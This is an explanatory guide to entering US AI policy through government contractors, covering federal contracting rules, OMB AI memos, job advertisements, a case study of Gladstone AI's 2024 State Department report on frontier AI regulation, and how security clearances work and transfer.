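# Working for Government Contractors and Consultancies as a Route into US AI Policy

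## What do government contractors do, and where does AI policy come in?

A government contractor is a private firm that works for the government under a contract, and the firm's employees are also called contractors. Some firms build fighter jets, while others supply office workers who write an agency's memos, keep its spreadsheets and prepare its officials for meetings. US agencies now use AI in their own work and must follow White House rules when they do, which has given this second group of firms a new line of business.

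People who want to influence US AI policy sometimes consider working for government contractors or consultancies. The main alternative is direct hire, which means working for a government agency as a career civil servant, a fixed-term employee or a political appointee. The firms have little in common beyond their customer. Booz Allen Hamilton is one of the largest sellers of services to the government, while Gladstone AI is a small advisory firm best known for one report to the State Department.

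### How a contract reaches an analyst's desk

According to a federal contractor who described the job in 2022 for people choosing a career, agencies buy labour partly because hiring is hard. The contractor says a freeze can stop an agency from filling posts, and Congress changes budgets from year to year, so managers like help that they can cut back without dismissing anyone.

A contract typically starts with a notice like the Department of Veterans Affairs' *AI Governance and Trustworthy AI Framework Compliance* (2026). The department posted it on 15 May and gave firms three weeks to respond. It wanted a contractor to write and maintain the documentation, attestations and monitoring plans that White House and department rules require for its AI systems.

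Before such a notice appears, the office that wants help forms a team of contracting, legal, budget and technical staff, studies the market, and nominates a contracting officer's representative, the official who will oversee the work. Schwabe's *Part 7—Acquisition Planning* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new purchasing rules, describes these steps. At this stage, firms are already attending the agency's "industry days" and giving free advice, hoping that the eventual request will suit what they sell.

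The agency then issues a request for proposals, including a statement of work that sets out what the winner must deliver, by when and within what limits. Firms submit written bids. Agencies often want proof that a bidder has solved the same problem before, so firms team up to cover one another's gaps. They also recruit before they know whether they have won. For example, FWI's *AI Risk Management & Evaluation SME* advertised a job for a subject-matter expert that would exist only if the firm won the contract.

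Work starts soon after the agency picks a winner. A Department of Defense (2024) work statement for Advana, the Pentagon's data and AI platform, required the contractor to hold a kickoff meeting on roles, expectations and plans within two weeks. The analyst then receives tasks through the contracting officer's representative. FWI expected its recruit to prepare briefs as that official directed.

Some agencies shorten the process with umbrella agreements. An office can order AI staff by labour category, one task order at a time, under the *AI Talent 2.0 BOA Ordering Guide* (2025) from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

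### Four kinds of work

Most outsiders picture advisory consulting when they think of this work. A team interviews staff, studies how the organisation works, recommends changes and leaves. Deloitte is a well-known employer of these consultants. In AI, one unnamed firm sought a senior *AI Governance & Strategy Advisor* to help a federal health agency decide on its AI strategy and how to govern its use of AI.

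In staff augmentation, the firm's employees carry out an agency's routine tasks alongside its own staff. Steampunk, an employee-owned firm in McLean, Virginia, provides this kind of staff. The duties in its *Policy Analyst* (2024) included drafting replies to official information requests and helping with the agency's AI reporting, both of which a permanent civil servant could do.

Research agencies buy more specialised help. At DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, government programme managers run the projects, and contractors support them by reviewing proposals, tracking technical progress and organising meetings with the researchers. This work is called systems engineering and technical assistance (SETA), and Strategic Analysis, Inc. is one company that hires people to do it. SETA contractors with technical training work close to funding decisions but don't have a vote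 on them.

Outside organisations run federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) under long-term government agreements. MITRE, a non-profit, operates several. An FFRDC's staff are not government employees, but they work more closely with the sponsoring agency than an ordinary firm's staff can, and they see more of the agency's data. In exchange, the FFRDC accepts limits on competing for other work.

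### One contractor's account of the job

The contractor who wrote in 2022 had worked for agencies including the Forest Service, NASA and the Justice Department, and thought that a clear majority of government contracts were for staff augmentation. That view was based on personal experience, without a count. The writer distinguished consulting, which improves a process, from staff augmentation, which means running the same process repeatedly as a civil servant would. Ambitious people sometimes turn staff augmentation jobs into consulting, but the writer treated that as the exception.

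The daily tasks were ordinary office work, nearly all of it remote at the time. The writer ran problem-solving sessions by video call, drew diagrams of how work moved through an office, analysed data in Excel, and turned the results into slides and briefs for executives. Contracts ran for fiscal years, whereas a commercial consulting project might last two or three months. One contract lasted 22 months, during which the writer held four or five roles.

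Firms also expect their staff to help win new business by working on proposals, marketing material and research into what agencies might want next. The writer estimated that this takes about an hour a night for a junior employee who already has a full week of client work. A partner may spend only a quarter of the week on client work.

The writer said bluntly that contractors carry out policy rather than make it. Even senior partners advise the executives who make decisions, and are rarely present when they make them. The writer suggested that people who want to make those decisions look to Congress, a political appointment or the senior civil service. This is one person's experience, and none of the agencies the writer listed has AI policy as its main business. But the purchasing rules support the central point, because they make much the same distinction between making policy and carrying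 it out.

### What a contractor may draft but not decide

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, forbids agencies to contract out "inherently governmental functions", tasks that only officials may perform. Under the FAR's *7.503 Policy* (2026), these include deciding agency policy and the content of regulations, setting budget priorities, and directing federal employees.

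Contractors may write analyses and strategy options for officials to use in developing policy. They may also help develop regulations, interpret statutes for officials, assist with another contract's statement of work, and serve as nonvoting advisers to the board that picks a winning bid. But they may not draft testimony to Congress, replies to congressional letters, or an agency's responses to its auditors.

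The Federal Acquisition Regulation acknowledges a grey area between the two lists. Permitted work can become inherently governmental depending on how the contractor does it and how closely officials supervise it. One of the situations the regulation warns about is contractors working where others might mistake them for agency employees. That warning is in tension with CDAO's desire for contractors to "fully integrate" into the offices they support. When the office requesting the work submits the statement of work, it must state in writing that none of the tasks is inherently governmental. Its assessment should consider how much the contract would limit officials' discretion.

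The government is now rewriting the whole FAR, and two versions of this rule are in use. The official code still has the older wording. The new wording dates from 15 August 2025, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Issues Revisions to Parts 7, 24, and 44*, and virtually all agencies have adopted the rewritten FAR through "deviations", or formal departures from the code. The Commerce Department (2025), for example, moved its effective date to 15 January 2026. The two versions hardly differ for a contractor's purposes. Schwabe's comparison shows that the new one replaces "shall" with "must" and uses plainer verbs throughout, but keeps every item on the reserved list.

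Formal rulemaking began in June 2026 with a release that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2026) described as the first of three. The proposal would move the passage on inherently governmental functions from Part 7, on planning, to Part 37, on services, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). The proposed rules set no date for the final version. In October, an industry commentator in FedScoop's *The government is asking industry to help rewrite how it buys technology* (2026) was still urging firms to take part.

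### A worked example: an agency's own use of AI

The main White House rules on agencies' own use of AI date from April 2025. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) told every agency to name a chief AI officer within 60 days and to publish a compliance plan within 180 days and a new one every two years until 2036. The largest agencies also need a governance board chaired by a deputy secretary or equivalent. The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety.

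In the table, the right-hand column follows the memo. The middle column is an inference from the FAR and from the job advertisements.

| Document | What a contractor can draft | Who approves or signs |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance plan | The text, after collecting facts from each office | The agency head is responsible; the agency sends the plan to OMB and publishes it |
| Yearly inventory of AI uses | The entries, with duplicates and gaps flagged | The chief AI officer maintains it; the agency submits it to OMB |
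| Finding that a listed use is not high-impact after all | A description of the system and what its output decides | An agency official submits the finding; the chief AI officer can reopen it |
| Impact assessment for a high-impact system | Sections on purpose, data quality and effects on privacy and civil rights | An accountable official accepts the risk, after independent review |
| Waiver from a safeguard | The supporting risk analysis | The chief AI officer, in person |

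The line is clearest for waivers. A chief AI officer may excuse a system from a safeguard only after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate that finding, even to another official. Vought's memo is looser about compliance plans, making agency heads responsible without specifying who must sign them. If a member of Congress writes to ask about a waiver, the contractor who prepared the analysis is not allowed to draft the reply.

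The case for working at a contractor is that busy officials will often change little in a competent draft, so whoever writes the impact assessment influences which risks the agency notices. This is plausible, and the FAR addresses the risk of contractors narrowing officials' discretion, which suggests that its drafters took the possibility seriously. But nobody appears to have counted how often officials sign such drafts unchanged.

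The subject matter is a bigger limitation. Vought expressly excluded regulation of AI use outside the agencies, along with AI in national security systems. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the memo behind the Veterans Affairs notice, has a similar exclusion for outside uses. An analyst on these contracts therefore works on questions such as whether a benefits office tested its software properly, and hardly at all on what AI companies may build. The work can still affect what companies build, because OMB calls the government the world's largest buyer and a vendor may change a product to keep such a customer. But most of this paperwork does not concern the risks of frontier models.

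The government is still producing AI paperwork. In August 2026, for example, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) was advising agencies on which AI hiring tools probably don't need the extra risk management, FedScoop reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

### What "AI policy analyst" means in a job advertisement

Contractors rarely use that exact title, and jobs with similar titles differ a lot. ClearanceJobs' *AI & Data Strategy Program Analyst*, an undated advertisement for a three-month contract that could become permanent, is at the administrative end and is almost pure staff augmentation. The recruit would keep a federal department's AI inventory, write talking points for its chief AI officer, take notes in meetings and follow up on what people had promised to do.

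Two other firms, FWI and Analytica, wanted specialists in the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from NIST, the government's standards institute. FWI's recruit would draft governance structures and plans for testing AI systems. Analytica's *AI Standards SME* would compare the framework with other standards, find the gaps, and draft suggested language for officials to review. Analytica says the recruit would present options "without decision authority", which reflects the FAR's distinction. Of all the jobs here, these two come closest to policy that reaches beyond one agency, because private companies also use NIST's framework.

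Steampunk's *Senior AI Governance Analyst* (2025) is closer to engineering. The analyst works with developers and evaluators to build governance requirements into AI systems from design to operation. Steampunk had used President Biden's executive order on AI to justify its 2024 job opening, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. By November the firm was hiring for similar work under different rules. Agencies seem to keep needing people who can turn White House documents into procedures, even when a particular document is revoked.

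These jobs require several years' experience. FWI and Analytica both asked for eight years. FWI also wanted five years on the NIST framework and related work, although NIST published the framework only in January 2023. An advertisement on ClearanceJobs for an adviser on AI governance in intelligence asked for fifteen years. Even the 2024 Steampunk post required three years with a master's degree or five with a bachelor's. The 2022 writer described firms recruiting undergraduates on campus and training them on the job. That is consistent with these advertisements, since a graduate could join as a general analyst and move into AI governance some years later. A handful of advertisements can't establish how often that happens.

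### Booz Allen: building AI and advising on it

A large contractor's "AI work" may have nothing to do with policy. The Advana contract, for example, was a data-engineering job that covered about 400 automated data pipelines and 30 machine-learning models. The Department of Defense also wanted AI governance put into practice, but this was one part of the work.

Booz Allen has also been focusing on building recently. The firm is speeding up Vellox, a set of cyber-defence products that pair human operators with AI agents, according to Washington Technology's *Booz Allen puts more emphasis on products in its new fiscal year* (2026). Its chief executive, Horacio Rozanski, told investors that releases due over the next 18 months would now come within the first half of the year. The firm had revenue of $11.2 billion in the fiscal year to March 2026 and ended the year with 31,500 employees, after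 a year of cuts. Washington Technology gives no figure for advice on AI rules, so the size of that business is unclear.

Booz Allen's move towards products is partly a response to the administration, which wants more contracts that pay a fixed price or pay for an outcome. Rozanski argued that customers who buy outcomes leave the firm freer to choose its technology. These customers also have less reason to care how many analysts it employs. An applicant who wants to work on AI policy should therefore ask which contract the job is under, and whether its statement of work calls for software or advice.

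## What did Gladstone AI's State Department report achieve?

Gladstone AI, a four-person firm, sold the State Department advice rather than software. In February 2024 it delivered a plan for regulating the world's most powerful AI systems. The plan attracted national press coverage and gave its authors a lasting credential. But the government has not adopted its most drastic proposal, a legal limit on the computing power used to train AI, and there is no public evidence that the plan changed an official decision.

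### From briefings to a contract

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who had founded an AI company in 2016, began briefing US officials on the risks of AI in 2021. Perrigo (2024) reported in TIME that officials at many of the early briefings agreed the risks were significant but said handling them was another team's job. In late 2021 the brothers found a willing office in the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams already worked across agencies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

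Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, then Gladstone's chief executive, briefed the bureau. In October 2022 the bureau put out a tender for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract, which dated from November, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. So the firm had helped create the demand for the work it then sold, much as larger contractors try to do at industry days. Luck also played a part, as Harris said in GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* that the founders had "happened upon" the State Department team.

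Gladstone AI spoke with more than 200 people, including government employees, outside experts and staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. It also ran workshops where government specialists in weapons of mass destruction looked for faults in its analysis and recommendations. It delivered the 247-page plan on 26 February 2024 and published it on 11 March.

### What the plan recommended

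In *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) warned that people might use advanced AI as a weapon, or that its developers might lose control of it. They argued that competition between the leading labs made both more likely, and proposed that the government act in stages. The executive branch would impose interim safeguards within one to three years, including export controls on the AI supply chain. Congress would then create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with power to make rules and issue licences, and would add civil and criminal liability. Treaties and an international agency would extend the system abroad.

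The licensing scheme would sort AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. A company would need government permission to train and deploy a model above one threshold, and training a model above a second, higher threshold would be illegal. The new agency would set both thresholds, and could raise them as evidence of safety built up or lower them if existing models turned out to be dangerous.

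To show how an agency might choose the thresholds, the report used a "breakout timeline", the time someone would need to match the best current AI system from scratch. Its example aimed for a timeline of 18 months to reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, under worst-case assumptions. According to *On the Gladstone Report* (Mowshowitz, 2024), a long and mostly sympathetic review, the resulting tiers started at 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, with the top tier forbidden. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so a model already on the market would have fallen into the forbidden tier. Mowshowitz thought 10²⁷ was the lowest ceiling anyone could realistically propose.

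Edouard Harris replied under the review that all the numbers were examples, and that any specific threshold would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but pointed out that readers would treat example numbers as proposals anyway.

Gladstone also recommended that the government urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, with prison as a possible penalty. Weights are the learned numbers that make a model work, and anyone who has them can run or modify it. Gladstone admitted that limits on computing power might stop working in the long run, because better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less computation.

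The bureau could not have enacted most of these recommendations. The licensing agency and the liability rules needed Congress, and the interim safeguards needed the White House and several departments. Only the international part was normal State Department business. The tender had concerned the much narrower question of whether one bureau should monitor AI.

The first page carried a disclaimer that the views were the authors' and not those of the department or the government. Egan reported in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* that a State Department official repeated this to CNN. The White House responded to the plan by praising President Biden's existing executive order on AI. None of this rejected the plan. The firm had offered options and left officials to decide, as the purchasing rules would suggest.

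### Objections, and how the authors answered them

Gregory Allen, who ran an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Perrigo that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the ceiling. Federal policy at the time used computing thresholds to trigger extra reporting and oversight, and Allen expected that to continue barring an outside shock. Mowshowitz objected that a year or two earlier, people would have called even a reporting threshold very unlikely. So far the government has not adopted the ceiling, as Allen expected.

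Allen had some sympathy with the worry about published weights, but asked whether open-source developers would move to Europe. Edouard Harris told Perrigo that the firm had spent a lot of time looking for an alternative to a ban. It kept the recommendation because users could cheaply strip the safeguards from a published model, and nobody could recall the model afterwards. Those reasons don't explain how a US law would bind people in other countries. For that, the plan relied on international agreement, which depended on other governments.

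Critics also attacked the interviews. Gladstone had informally asked staff at leading labs to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Egan noted that Gladstone itself had warned of bias in these estimates. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, endorsed a post that, according to VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*, was apparently about how unscientific the survey was. A commenter on the post suggested that a Twitter poll would be more representative.

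Mowshowitz shared many of the fears expressed in the report but was also unconvinced by this evidence. One key passage relied on three alarmed insiders, and a sceptic could reasonably assume that they were the three most worried people out of 200. Mowshowitz wanted to know what percentage of interviewees thought their lab was unprepared.

Jeremie Harris told GZERO that the firm had deliberately approached every main camp, including sceptics, and had spoken to executives and to policy, safety and capabilities staff. This is a sensible way to collect arguments and learn what happens inside labs, but it can't show how common an opinion is. The critics were right that the plan needed better evidence for any claim about that. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, was milder in TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), seeing "a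 lot of hype" but also real threats.

There was also a question about neutrality, because Beall had left Gladstone to start Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums). The PAC launched on the day the plan came out, and VentureBeat found the timing strange. Jeremie Harris said that the PAC was entirely independent, that Gladstone had no say in the launch date, and that the firm had taken no outside funding.

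### Did federal policy follow the plan?

The bureau's own decision is not publicly known, so outsiders can't tell whether the report served the purpose the bureau bought it for. Perrigo asked the State Department whether it had added AI to the risks it monitors, and got no answer.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), issued by a new administration in July 2025, took the opposite approach to two of Gladstone's main proposals. It left developers to decide whether to publish their weights and called on the government to create a "supportive environment" for open models. On exports, CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, contrasted President Biden's reliance on chip controls with President Trump's promotion of American AI abroad. Dean Ball, who says in *Biography* that he was the plan's main staff drafter, worked for the government as a White House adviser, not for a contractor.

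Policy in 2026 looks more like the Gladstone report. In June, President Trump asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and officials cannot approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). A classified threshold determines which models are covered (RUSI, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*).

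A second order and an industry accord followed in September. At the announcement, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. But two weeks later, Conner (2026) described the administration's framework as a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The framework was still unpublished, and it was unclear which models it covered.

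Government review before release is a step towards the licences that Gladstone proposed. But the firm wanted Congress to give a regulator legal powers, and wanted companies to need permission to train a model as well as to release it. The 2026 arrangements came from the White House, and parts of them are secret.

The resemblance is also weak evidence of influence, because Gladstone was far from alone in proposing such a system. Mowshowitz was already calling it the "standard compute limit regime" in March 2024, and had heard the same 10²³ figure from other campaigners. By 2026 officials had much more capable models to worry about, and the June reviews targeted those with the strongest cyber abilities. An official's recollection or a citation in an order's background papers would be better evidence, but neither appears to be public.

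The best case for the plan is that it worked indirectly. Jeremie Harris says Gladstone briefed people from cabinet secretaries to working-level staff. Its workshops also brought together weapons experts from several agencies. Some of these people may have remembered the arguments when the subject became urgent. Mowshowitz also thought a government-commissioned document could give newcomers "social permission" to take the risks seriously. Such influence is plausible but very hard to measure.

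### Where Beall and the firm went next

Beall's career is the clearest success, although it began before Gladstone. Beall had been the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Mark Beall*. The super PAC aimed to pass AI safety legislation by the end of 2024, but Congress passed no such law. Beall is now president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, and has testified to Congress. FAS's short profile, *Mark Beall, Jr*, gives the title as president of government affairs and says the work involves dealing with Congress and the executive branch. It also lists the State Department report among Beall's credentials, so the report still has some professional value whether or not officials acted on it, though it is impossible to say how much it added to a senior Pentagon job.

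The Harris brothers later turned from licensing to security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how a national project to build superintelligence could protect its data centres, chips, software and staff, and how it might keep the AI itself under control. According to *Securing Superintelligence*, a podcast interview by The Cognitive Revolution, the brothers drew on research with intelligence officials and technical experts, and presented the problem as a dilemma between racing China and losing control of the technology.

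Two months later, in June 2025, Gladstone won a much larger contract for a different kind of work, helping the Air Force modernise flight testing with AI. The three-year agreement has a ceiling of $4,999,999. Gladstone was the only bidder, according to HigherGov's *FA930125D0005* (2025), a commercial copy of federal contract data.

The ceiling is only the most the Air Force can order. Federal Compass' *Air Force Award* lists a first order of $570,000, and a later version of the listing gives a total of $720,000, or 14% of the ceiling. The customer is the 412th Test Wing, which tests aircraft and has no role in regulating AI companies.

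The firm had other Air Force work too. Sweetspot's *GLADSTONE.AI, INC*, another commercial database, lists three Air Force awards worth about $1.3 million to $1.4 million in all, more than five times the value of the State Department contract. On these figures, the Air Force has been the bigger customer, although Gladstone's policy writing made it known. HigherGov's *Gladstone.Ai* lists the firm's main registered line of business as computer training.

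### What $250,000 pays for

The State Department's fee was small for the amount of work. Divided among three authors, $250,000 comes to roughly $83,000 each. About 16 months passed between the award in November 2022 and delivery in February 2024, which makes the yearly rate $62,500 per author. The authors gave the working time as thirteen months, which would raise the yearly rate to about $77,000.

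These figures are upper limits on what the contract could have paid the authors, assuming that all three worked on it full-time. The same money also had to cover the firm's overheads, any travel to meet researchers in the US and Britain, and anyone else who helped. The contract seems to have covered more than one document, since the plan cites an earlier survey of AI technologies labelled "Deliverable 2". The sums look less meagre if the authors had other paid work at the time. Either way, the contract left little money for a junior salary.

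### What a junior applicant can infer

The founders had contacts in government and the AI labs before they won the contract. The Harris brothers had been through Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley start-up programme, when Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, ran it, and they had friends at the leading labs. Beall had worked at the Pentagon. Together they could get meetings with officials, persuade a bureau that it needed a study, and call the people they wanted to interview. A graduate who joined such a firm would not immediately have those contacts.

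Gladstone is also an unusual case, because people know about it only after TIME and CNN covered its report. A commissioned study that an official reads once and files away leaves little public trace, so an applicant who judges small advisory firms by Gladstone is probably overestimating how much attention such firms' work gets.

Still, a very small firm has attractions for a junior employee. A new analyst might sit in on briefings and interviews that a large contractor would reserve for senior staff, and might write whole sections of a report instead of formatting slides. Over time, the analyst could also build relationships with the founders' contacts. This is a reasonable guess about how small teams work, but Gladstone's record can't confirm it because all three people named on the plan's title page are founders.

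Someone who joined Gladstone in 2023 to work on AI regulation could have found two years later that its main paying customer wanted help with flight tests. A small firm has few other projects to offer an employee who doesn't want that work.

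## Do clearances and knowledge of government carry over to AI policy jobs?

Most junior contractors leave their firm without a well-known report to their name. They may still leave with a security clearance, an official finding that they may see classified information up to a stated level. They should also have some process knowledge, a practical understanding of how agencies buy things, set budgets, and draft, approve and carry out decisions. The clearance mainly helps people heading for defence or intelligence work, and even then it saves only months. Process knowledge is useful in more jobs but is harder to prove to an employer.

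### How someone gets a clearance

Only an agency or an approved contractor can start the clearance process for someone, which is called sponsorship. The applicant must be a US citizen whose job requires classified access. *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the research organisation RAND, describes a process of up to six steps.

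The employer first makes a conditional job offer and arranges sponsorship. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire on topics such as foreign contacts, drug use, debts and arrests. After an initial screening, applicants sometimes receive an interim clearance. Investigators check the answers against records and may interview the applicant. An adjudicator at the sponsoring agency then weighs the file against 13 published guidelines. Very little in a person's past is automatically disqualifying, but lying about something on the form can hurt an application more than disclosing it would.

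The last step is continuous vetting, in which automated record checks run as long as the person stays in the job. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts about 95% of federal background investigations, stopped offering the old periodic reinvestigations in June 2026, with a few exceptions.

Clearances have three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much damage a leak could do. Much intelligence material is also labeled "sensitive compartmented information" (SCI), and a Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to it. Contractors need a separate nomination. At a March meeting of the government's industrial security committee, NISPPAC (2026), industry members complained that problems with this process had gone unresolved for over a year. An Air Force pilot program had cut SCI processing times by 60–80%, but the other services had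 not yet copied it.

Separately from any clearance, the government decides whether a person's character and conduct make them fit to work for it at all. This is called a suitability decision for most civil servants and a fitness decision for contractors. Some jobs without classified access are "public trust" positions, because misconduct in them could damage confidence in the government.

The AI paperwork jobs at civilian agencies don't involve national security systems, so a contractor who drafts AI compliance plans for a benefits agency may pass a fitness check and never get a clearance. Jobs that come with a clearance are more likely to be in defence or intelligence.

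### How long it takes

Contractors waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one, according to DCSA figures that ClearanceJobs reported in September 2026. In the Top Secret cases, DCSA took 20 days to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126, more than half the total, to decide.

The government-wide figures are much lower. For the first three months of 2026, the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 148 days for the tier that includes Top Secret and 85 for the tier that includes Secret, against targets of 75 and 40. But these figures cover only the fastest 90% of cases, whereas the contractor averages cover all of them. ClearanceJobs points out that the government-wide data also include many military recruits. The longer waits are therefore a better basis for a contractor's plans.

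About 80% of the people agencies vet can start work before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies supplied data for that estimate. In the same report, agencies made preliminary decisions in 24 days for the higher tier and 11 for the lower one. Starting work doesn't necessarily mean seeing classified material, so a new recruit may spend months on the unclassified part of the job.

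The backlog is growing again. DCSA's pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the spring quarter, according to the council's supplement, though a chart in its main report shows 121,000 for the later figure. In March another 12,000 cases were stuck at the decision stage, including 3,000 at the Top Secret level. DCSA had sped up its investigations, and the finished cases then piled up with the adjudicators.

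All these numbers are somewhat suspect. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, checked official clearance data from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found that 86% of the timeliness figures were inaccurate. Much of the data the government published for 2020–2024 understated the waits. Officials said they had corrected the main calculation for data from fiscal year 2025 onwards.

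Contractors make up about a quarter of cleared people. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) counted 1,030,280 contractors among the 4,243,937 people eligible for access to classified information in October 2019, or 24%. That count is old, but contractors were also about 25% of people in DCSA's continuous vetting programme in 2026.

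### What happens to the clearance when someone leaves

A person who leaves a cleared job loses access to classified information but stays eligible for it for a time. A new employer can restore access if the new job needs it. Reciprocity, one agency's acceptance of a clearance or background check granted by another, is supposed to make this quick. Under the U.S. Code (2012), with few qualifications, completed investigations and decisions "shall be accepted by all agencies." A 2018 directive repeated the rule with some exceptions. In most cases, the directive spares people a new questionnaire or investigation, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

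Clearance transfers within the Pentagon take up to two days. Moves between agencies can be harder, because 17 of the 31 agencies GAO surveyed said they sometimes distrusted other agencies' clearance processes, Government Executive (2024) reported. The same review found that 66 of 109 contractors were at least somewhat satisfied with reciprocity, the practice of agencies accepting one another's clearances, according to ClearanceJobs. GAO found the official data too unreliable to show how often agencies grant reciprocity.

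Continuous vetting has added a source of delay. If an automated check turns up an arrest or a debt, the person may be unable to move to another contract until someone resolves the alert. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reported that contractors were asking DCSA for expected processing times. Some agencies also require a polygraph, which an incoming employee may not have taken. Clearance reciprocity does not remove a new employer's own hiring checks. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center lists pre-hire medical examinations and character questionnaires as causes of delay that people mistake for clearance problems.

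Sources disagree about how long an unused clearance lasts. According to ClearanceJobs, under the newer rules someone who has been away for less than 36 months needs only a new questionnaire and fingerprints, provided nothing worrying turns up. Between 36 months and five years, DCSA runs selected checks, and after five years the person starts again. But *Sitting in LOJ?*, a post on a job site for cleared workers, cites a 2025 DCSA guide that still requires a new investigation after 24 months. The government may be partway through the change, since its central records system was not due to handle the newer procedure until September 2026. Until DCSA settles the matter, it is safer to assume 24 months.

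That limit affects anyone who plans to go from a contractor to a think tank and later into government, because the clearance could lose most of its value during two years at the think tank.

### Which AI policy jobs need one

There is no official list of policy jobs that require clearances, but a job's subject matter is a good guide. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies require clearances for most policy posts, often at Top Secret level with SCI access. National Security Council staff in the White House generally need them too, as do staff in State Department offices that deal with weapons, intelligence or sensitive technology.

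In Congress, staff on the intelligence and armed services committees commonly need clearances, while most aides who handle AI for an individual member do not. Most think tanks and advocacy groups don't require clearances either, though RAND and a few others do classified research. At civilian agencies, the requirement depends on the job. An official who writes rules for a health department's AI tools probably doesn't need a clearance, but one who works on the security of AI chips might.

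Demand may be moving towards cleared staff. The threshold for the government's 2026 reviews of frontier models is classified, so at least some officials who apply it must have clearances. But few people can work on these reviews, and the number of posts that require access isn't public.

### Would an agency sponsor a good candidate anyway?

The main objection to taking a contractor job for the clearance is that a later employer can sponsor a new one. The evidence mostly supports this. The head of the Pentagon's clearance appeals office told the March meeting that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. That figure somewhat overstates first-time applicants' chances, because it includes people who already had clearances, and people who expect to fail may never apply. Still, the obstacle for most candidates is how long the process takes.

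The time a clearance might save is roughly the chance that the next job needs one, times the chance that the existing clearance transfers, times the months of waiting avoided. The probabilities below are illustrative guesses, and the waits of five and eight months are rounded from the official 148 and 243 days.

| Applicant's aim | Next job needs a clearance | Clearance transfers | Months avoided | Expected saving |
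|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress or a think tank | 20% | 80% | 5 | 0.8 months |
| Undecided | 50% | 80% | 5 | 2 months |
| Defence or intelligence, perhaps at another contractor | 90% | 80% | 8 | 5.8 months |

If the contractor job lasts two years, the clearance saves less than a quarter of that time, even in the most favourable row. The figures also assume that the job brings a clearance. If the chance of that is 50%, each expected saving halves. If the later employer lets new recruits start after a preliminary clearance decision, the saving could shrink to a few weeks.

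The calculation undervalues contractor work in one respect, because it leaves out the salary and experience the person gains during the two years. It should compare those gains with what the person would have gained from their best alternative job over the same period.

Some employers won't wait for a new hire to get a clearance. A firm that has just won a classified contract may need people who can start immediately, and an office with an urgent vacancy may prefer a cleared candidate to a slightly better one without a clearance. This is the best argument for getting a clearance early, but it applies mostly to people who already know they want to work on national security.

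### How purchasing rules become AI policy

Knowledge of government processes doesn't expire after two years, and it is useful in offices that never handle classified material. A good example is knowing how government purchasing works, which can also influence what vendors build.

In April 2025, OMB issued a memo on using AI and another on buying it, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. The second memo required agencies to revise their purchasing procedures by the end of the year. Their contracts must prohibit vendors from using non-public government data to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies must also protect themselves against dependence on one supplier, for instance by ensuring they can move their data elsewhere.

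OMB brought this about with a memo, which each agency then turned into procedures and contract terms. Congress did not pass a new law on training data. A company that wants these contracts has to keep government data out of its ordinary training process, and may find it easier to offer other customers the same protection, though it is unclear how often this happens. The memo excludes national security systems, so it doesn't cover some of the government's most consequential uses of AI.

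A contractor who supports such a purchase can see where a policy idea is hard to carry out. For example, a proposal might require AI vendors to report serious incidents to the government. To put this in a contract, someone has to define a serious incident, set a deadline, and name the office that receives the report. They also have to decide whether the duty covers the vendor's suppliers, and what the agency can do if the vendor fails to report. The agency may also have to renegotiate existing contracts or leave them alone until they come up for renewal.

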